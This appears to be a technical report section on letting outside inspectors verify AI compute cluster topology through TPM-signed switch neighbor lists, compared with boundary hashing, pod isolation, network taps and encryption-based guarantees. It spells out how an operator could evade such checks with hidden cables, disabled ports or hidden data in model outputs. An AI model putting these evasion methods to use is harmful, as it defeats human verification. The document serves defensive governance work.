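L3DL's signed messages, despite their limits, would have been more useful to an inspector than MACsec. But switch makers could add a signed list of neighbors to the existing certificates and key exchange without introducing a new discovery protocol.

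## What an outside inspector could conclude from signed link records

If switch makers added signed neighbor lists, and every switch in the example network of 1,024 GPUs could produce one on request, an inspector could rebuild the map of declared cables without trusting the operator's controller. The lists would be much weaker evidence about undeclared cables, which matter most under a rule that keeps clusters separate.

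### The contents of a signed list

Most of the procedure already exists. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes how a switch can prove its identity and report the software it started with. It doesn't cover connectivity, so the port entries in this table would be new.

| Item | Example for leaf-07 | What the inspector can check |
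|---|---|---|
| Signer | Factory certificate with the serial number of leaf-07 | Which device signed the list |
| Challenge | A random number that the inspector has just chosen | That the list is not an old one |
| Time | 14:00:03, from the switch's own clock | How the list fits with earlier ones from the same switch |
| Software measurement | Hashes of the programs that the switch loaded at startup | Whether the switch started with known software |
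| 64 port entries | Port 33 faces port 13 of the device with spine-01's certificate | Where each cable leads |

The list needs an entry for every port, including "no signal" for an unused one. Otherwise the operator could hide a cable by leaving out its port.

The inspector should not rely on the time in the list, because the operator can set the switch's clock. But if the inspector sends the challenge at 14:00:00 and receives the answer at 14:00:05, the switch must have signed within those five seconds.

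The key that signs software measurements cannot sign the port entries directly. It is in a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and the manufacturer allows it to sign only the chip's own reports so that other software cannot use it to sign a fabricated report. However, each report has a field of up to 32 bytes for a random number from the verifier, called the challenge. The switch could fill this field with a hash of the challenge and the port entries. One signature would then cover the entries, the challenge and the software measurement, and the inspector could check the entries and the challenge by recalculating the hash.

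Fedorkow and colleagues' measurement method leaves out continuous checks of running software, and they don't consider containers. An operator who replaced SONiC's LLDP container after startup might therefore get a valid signature on a false list of links.

Arista already supports part of this procedure. Mahabaleshwar (2026) describes one Arista service that verifies a switch's TPM-based identity and another that checks its startup measurements. NVIDIA has gone further, but only inside a single server. The tool in NVIDIA's *Architecture* verifies signed reports from the GPUs, then from the switches that connect them, and finally checks whether the connections match the expected configuration. NVIDIA says the tool works on a system with eight GPUs and four switches. By comparison, the example network has 48 switches and 1,024 network cards, possibly from several companies.

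### The inspector's procedure

1. The operator declares its devices, their serial numbers, the links between them and the GPUs in each cluster. The inspector gets trust anchors and lists of known software directly from the manufacturers.
2. The inspector sends a new random number to every device and sets a deadline for the answers.
3. The inspector checks each signature, certificate and software measurement. If a check fails, the inspector treats that device's entries as unsigned.
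4. The inspector matches the two ends of each link. Port 33 of leaf-07 must name port 13 of spine-01, and port 13 of spine-01 must name port 33 of leaf-07.
5. The inspector lists every port without a match and notes the reason. The neighbor may not have answered, the two ends may disagree, the port may be active without an identified neighbor, or it may have no signal.
6. Starting from one GPU, the inspector follows the matched links to find all the GPUs it can reach, then compares the result with the declaration.

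If the operator declared two clusters of 512 GPUs each, a search that follows matched links from one GPU should stop after 512. A single matched link between the two clusters would raise the total to 1,024. But a match does not rule out a hidden switch that relays messages between the two ends of the link.

In step 3, a modified switch could forward the challenge to an unmodified one and return that switch's answer. Fedorkow and colleagues counter this by requiring the same serial number in two certificates, one for the switch's identity and one for its software reports. The switch may also have a label with this number, which a visitor can check.

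Someone could also move a genuine TPM into a counterfeit switch, which might then be impossible to tell apart from a genuine switch remotely. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend that the device's owner protect it physically, but that is little help to an inspector who suspects the owner of cheating.

### Three versions of the example network

The number of vendors whose devices sign records of a link depends on who made the devices and whether the servers report. In this table, vendor C makes the network cards, and each card signs an entry for its own port unless the servers report nothing.

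| Version of the network | Links that two vendors confirm | Links that one vendor confirms | Links that no vendor confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switches from vendor A, cards from C | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Leaves from A, spines from B, cards from C | 2,048 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves from A, spines from B, servers that report nothing | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |

If one vendor made all the switches, only the server links would connect equipment from two vendors. If that vendor also made the network cards, as NVIDIA can, all 2,048 links would have the same vendor's equipment at both ends.

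Servers that report nothing are a bigger problem than a single switch vendor. Without their reports, the leaves could sign only that 1,024 ports are active. Even if the signed lists showed two separate groups of switches, each with 16 leaves and 8 spines, as the operator declared, one server could have four network cards in each group. Data could then cross between the groups through the fast connections inside that server, and the map of the switches would still look correct.

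Signed entries from the network cards would expose this server only if the inspector knew which cards it contained. Each server would therefore also have to sign a list of its network cards and GPUs.

### Whether two vendors are independent witnesses

A second vendor's signature adds much less if the same flaw or insider could falsify both, and switches of different brands can have a lot in common.

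The devices at the two ends of a link can have keys from the same source. Fedorkow and colleagues allow owners to install their own keys, so an operator can have a uniform set of identities across several brands. The Arista service that Mahabaleshwar describes can also replace a switch's owner certificates. An inspector who accepted such certificates would depend on the operator for both signatures.

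Leaf and spine switches from different vendors can also run the same software. If both ran SONiC, they could have the same LLDP program, with the same flaws.

Shared Broadcom chips are a smaller problem, because the operating system writes the link records. A flaw in Broadcom's driver could still cause both brands to record the wrong port number. Shared chips would also make comparing traffic counts from the two ends of a link a weaker check.

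The next table applies this to the version with leaf switches from vendor A, spine switches from B and cards from C. "Source" means a company whose keys and software the operator cannot change.

| What the devices share | Links with two independent sources | Links with one | Links that depend on the operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither keys nor software | 2,048 | 0 | 0 |
| One outside company's version of SONiC on all switches | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
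| Keys that the operator issued to every device | 0 | 0 | 2,048 |

If the operator built its own version of SONiC for all the switches, the evidence for the 1,024 links between them would also depend on the operator alone.

An operator is more likely to find usable flaws in both vendors' switches if the vendors share even some of their code. Suppose the operator has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw in each vendor's switches. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance of finding one in both is 1 percent. If half of each vendor's risk comes from shared code, the chance rises to about 5 percent.

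Even fully independent vendors would provide this protection only for declared links, because the operator chooses where an undeclared cable goes. In the network with leaves from vendor A and spines from vendor B, a hidden cable between two leaves has vendor A's switches at both ends, so the operator would need to defeat only vendor A's protections.

To be independent, the two brands would need separate factory keys, separately written software, and different chips and drivers, and no administrator could be able to alter the signing software on both. The vendors should have no reason to help the operator, and if the operator is a government, the vendors should not both be under its authority.

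The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about cloud companies. Customers have some protection against collusion when the hardware vendor and the cloud company are different companies, but cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. The group, which develops the TPM specifications, also warns that software hashes offer no meaningful assurance if a state forces the company to install compromised software.

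*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a stricter standard for the computers that evaluate evidence. It calls for at least three systems with different supply chains, hardware and software. The operator's side, the inspector's side and a third party would each trust one of them. Two brands of commercial switch would fall well short of that standard.

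### Cables and switches missing from the lists

An operator who had declared two clusters of 512 GPUs could wire the backend exactly as promised and connect the clusters elsewhere. The simplest way would be to run a cable between spare network cards in two servers, one in each cluster. That one cable could be enough for some kinds of training. Because it would bypass the switches, all 3,072 switch ports would still have matching entries.

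Leaving a switch out of the report would be easier to detect. If the operator omitted spine-16, each of the 32 leaves would still list it as the neighbor on two ports, so the inspector would find 64 ports with no matching record. To hide the omission, the operator would have to make all 32 leaves sign false entries.

Ports declared empty are harder to verify, because "no signal" describes only the moment of signing. The operator could turn off a port when the challenge arrived and turn it back on afterward. To detect this, each entry could include the total bytes the port has carried since the switch last started. A TPM report includes a count of restarts, so the inspector could tell whether a restart had zeroed the totals. This would work only if the signing software prevented administrators from resetting the totals.

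An inspector could use power figures to detect large omissions. At 1 kilowatt each, the declared switches would use 48 kilowatts, while the GPUs would use about 717 kilowatts if they are H100s.

| Omission | Would port counts reveal it? | Would power figures? | Would a site visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cable between spare network cards in two servers | No | No | Yes, if inspectors examine those servers |
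| A second network of 48 switches joining the same servers | No | Perhaps, from an extra 48 kW | Yes, if inspectors trace the servers' cables |
| One spine left out of the report | Yes, from 64 unmatched leaf ports | No, it uses only about 1 kW | Yes |
| A cable in a port declared empty | Only if the entries include past traffic | No | Only if the cable is there that day |
| 512 undeclared GPUs with their own switches | No | Yes, from at least 358 kW | Yes, if inspectors can enter every room |

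The extra 48 kilowatts would be hard to distinguish from normal changes in the GPUs' workload. Power figures are therefore better for finding undeclared GPUs than for finding undeclared connections between declared ones.

Site visits are the most useful of the three, but they are expensive. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, while noting that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous.

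Checking a random sample of cables would save work but could easily miss a single hidden device. By Cankaya's formula for random samples, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding a problem that affects 1 percent of the cables, or about 20 of the 2,048. If the operator had tampered with only one cable, 300 checks would have about a 15 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would have to check 1,946 cables to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

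Inspectors drew this sample from the list of declared cables, so it cannot include an undeclared one. They should therefore also pick racks at random and account for every cable in them.

### The Oxford design: hashing traffic at the boundary

Some proposals avoid relying on the operator's switches. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published one of them, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, in April 2026. It would put a gateway on every link between a data center and the outside world:

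1. The gateway overwrites parts of the packet headers that could carry hidden messages, and it evens out the timing of the packets.
2. It calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends only these hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this transmission, so the operator can check that nothing else gets out.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The inspector can later choose a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation to check that it produces the same output.

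The aim is to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the operator might have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. The paper estimates that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

Some information could still leak through AI models' outputs. These vary slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bit in each token (a word or part of a word) by imitating this variation. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. On the same assumptions, the example network's 1,024 GPUs would need about 15 months.

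The design treats the data center as one unit and includes little detail about its internal wiring. The paper leaves taps on the backend network to later work and does not address how to find undeclared computing equipment. Signed link records would at least provide evidence of whether the 1,024 GPUs form one cluster or two, which the paper's hashes could not show directly.

Signed records could also help an inspector test the assumption the design depends on, that no other communication path leaves the building. The inspector could look first at any switch port connected to an unlisted device. The frontend and management switches would have to sign their records too, because a secret exit is at least as likely there as in the backend. Signed records would not reveal a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power lines, both of which the paper mentions as risks.

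### The MIRI design: separate pods under guard

Cankaya, the first-listed author of the Oxford paper, builds on it in the MIRI overview, so the overview is not an independent endorsement of the idea. The overview applies the boundary to smaller units. When a cluster is running finished models, each pod of a few hundred accelerators could have its own backend network, with only a monitored frontend link to the outside. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, or inspectors would need taps on the backend and storage networks.

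The example network could become four such pods, each with 256 GPUs, 8 leaves and 4 spines. The signed lists should then show four groups with no links between them.

The MIRI design relies on physical security to ensure that the wiring is correct. Guards or cameras would monitor who enters and which devices they touch, sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors would examine random samples of certain components. Cankaya treats any chip that the inspector's side did not make as untrusted, even after inspection. By that standard, a signature from a commercial switch would never be sufficient proof.

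Signed link records could still be useful between visits. An operator that falsified its lists would have to keep them consistent at every challenge, and a visitor who found a cable that contradicted a signed list would have lasting evidence of the discrepancy. This could deter an operator that wants to avoid getting caught. But Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating or a fault, so both sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating it.

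Inspectors could also tap the backend. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that this would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of what the whole data center costs, compared with about 0.01 percent for taps at the boundary. Taps on the cables between leaf and spine switches would miss traffic that stayed within one leaf or one server.

Every path that matters needs at least one tap, and Cankaya considers a wire's location better evidence than the addresses in packet headers. Installers could use signed records to identify the 1,024 cables to tap and to learn if the operator declared more later. The taps could also capture the switches' LLDP messages, which would help confirm that each tap was on the right cable.

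A third approach would enforce the declared map instead of only checking it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists "bridge devices" that join supposedly separate clusters as a possible attack. In its design, the operator declares which devices may send data to which others. A secure processor attached to each accelerator encrypts outgoing data and shares the key only with the declared recipients. An undeclared cable could still carry the data, but a GPU without the key could not decrypt it.

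This would control the logical topology even if the inspector lacked a complete list of cables. It would be much harder to introduce than signed lists, because the strongest version needs new or modified hardware for every accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the data an H100 sends toward the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5 percent of its computing power.

### Why operators would object

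Operators have security reasons to keep these records private. Fedorkow and colleagues note that administrators may not want to disclose which software versions their devices run, because attackers could look for known flaws in them. A signed list would also show how the switches are connected, so anyone who stole all 48 lists could see which switches had a vulnerable version and how many GPUs depended on them.

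The lists could also reveal business plans. A competitor could count the idle spine ports in a design like Cisco's to estimate how much the operator intended to expand.

False alarms are another concern. The Trusted Computing Group points out that large AI machines need almost all their parts to work, and that one wrong result could get hardware worth millions condemned. An operator would not want to stop a training run because a faulty security chip missed the inspector's deadline.

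One compromise would be to evaluate the lists inside the operator's building. The MIRI overview describes an isolated set of computers that receives confidential data and releases only a short result that both sides agreed on. For the link records, that result might be only "two groups of 512 GPUs, no unmatched ports". Matching 4,096 port entries would be far easier than the AI computations these computers are meant to repeat.

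The inspector would learn very little about the operator's business this way, but would also be less able to detect cheating. Without the serial numbers, for example, the inspector could not check the map against the switch makers' sales records for missing equipment.
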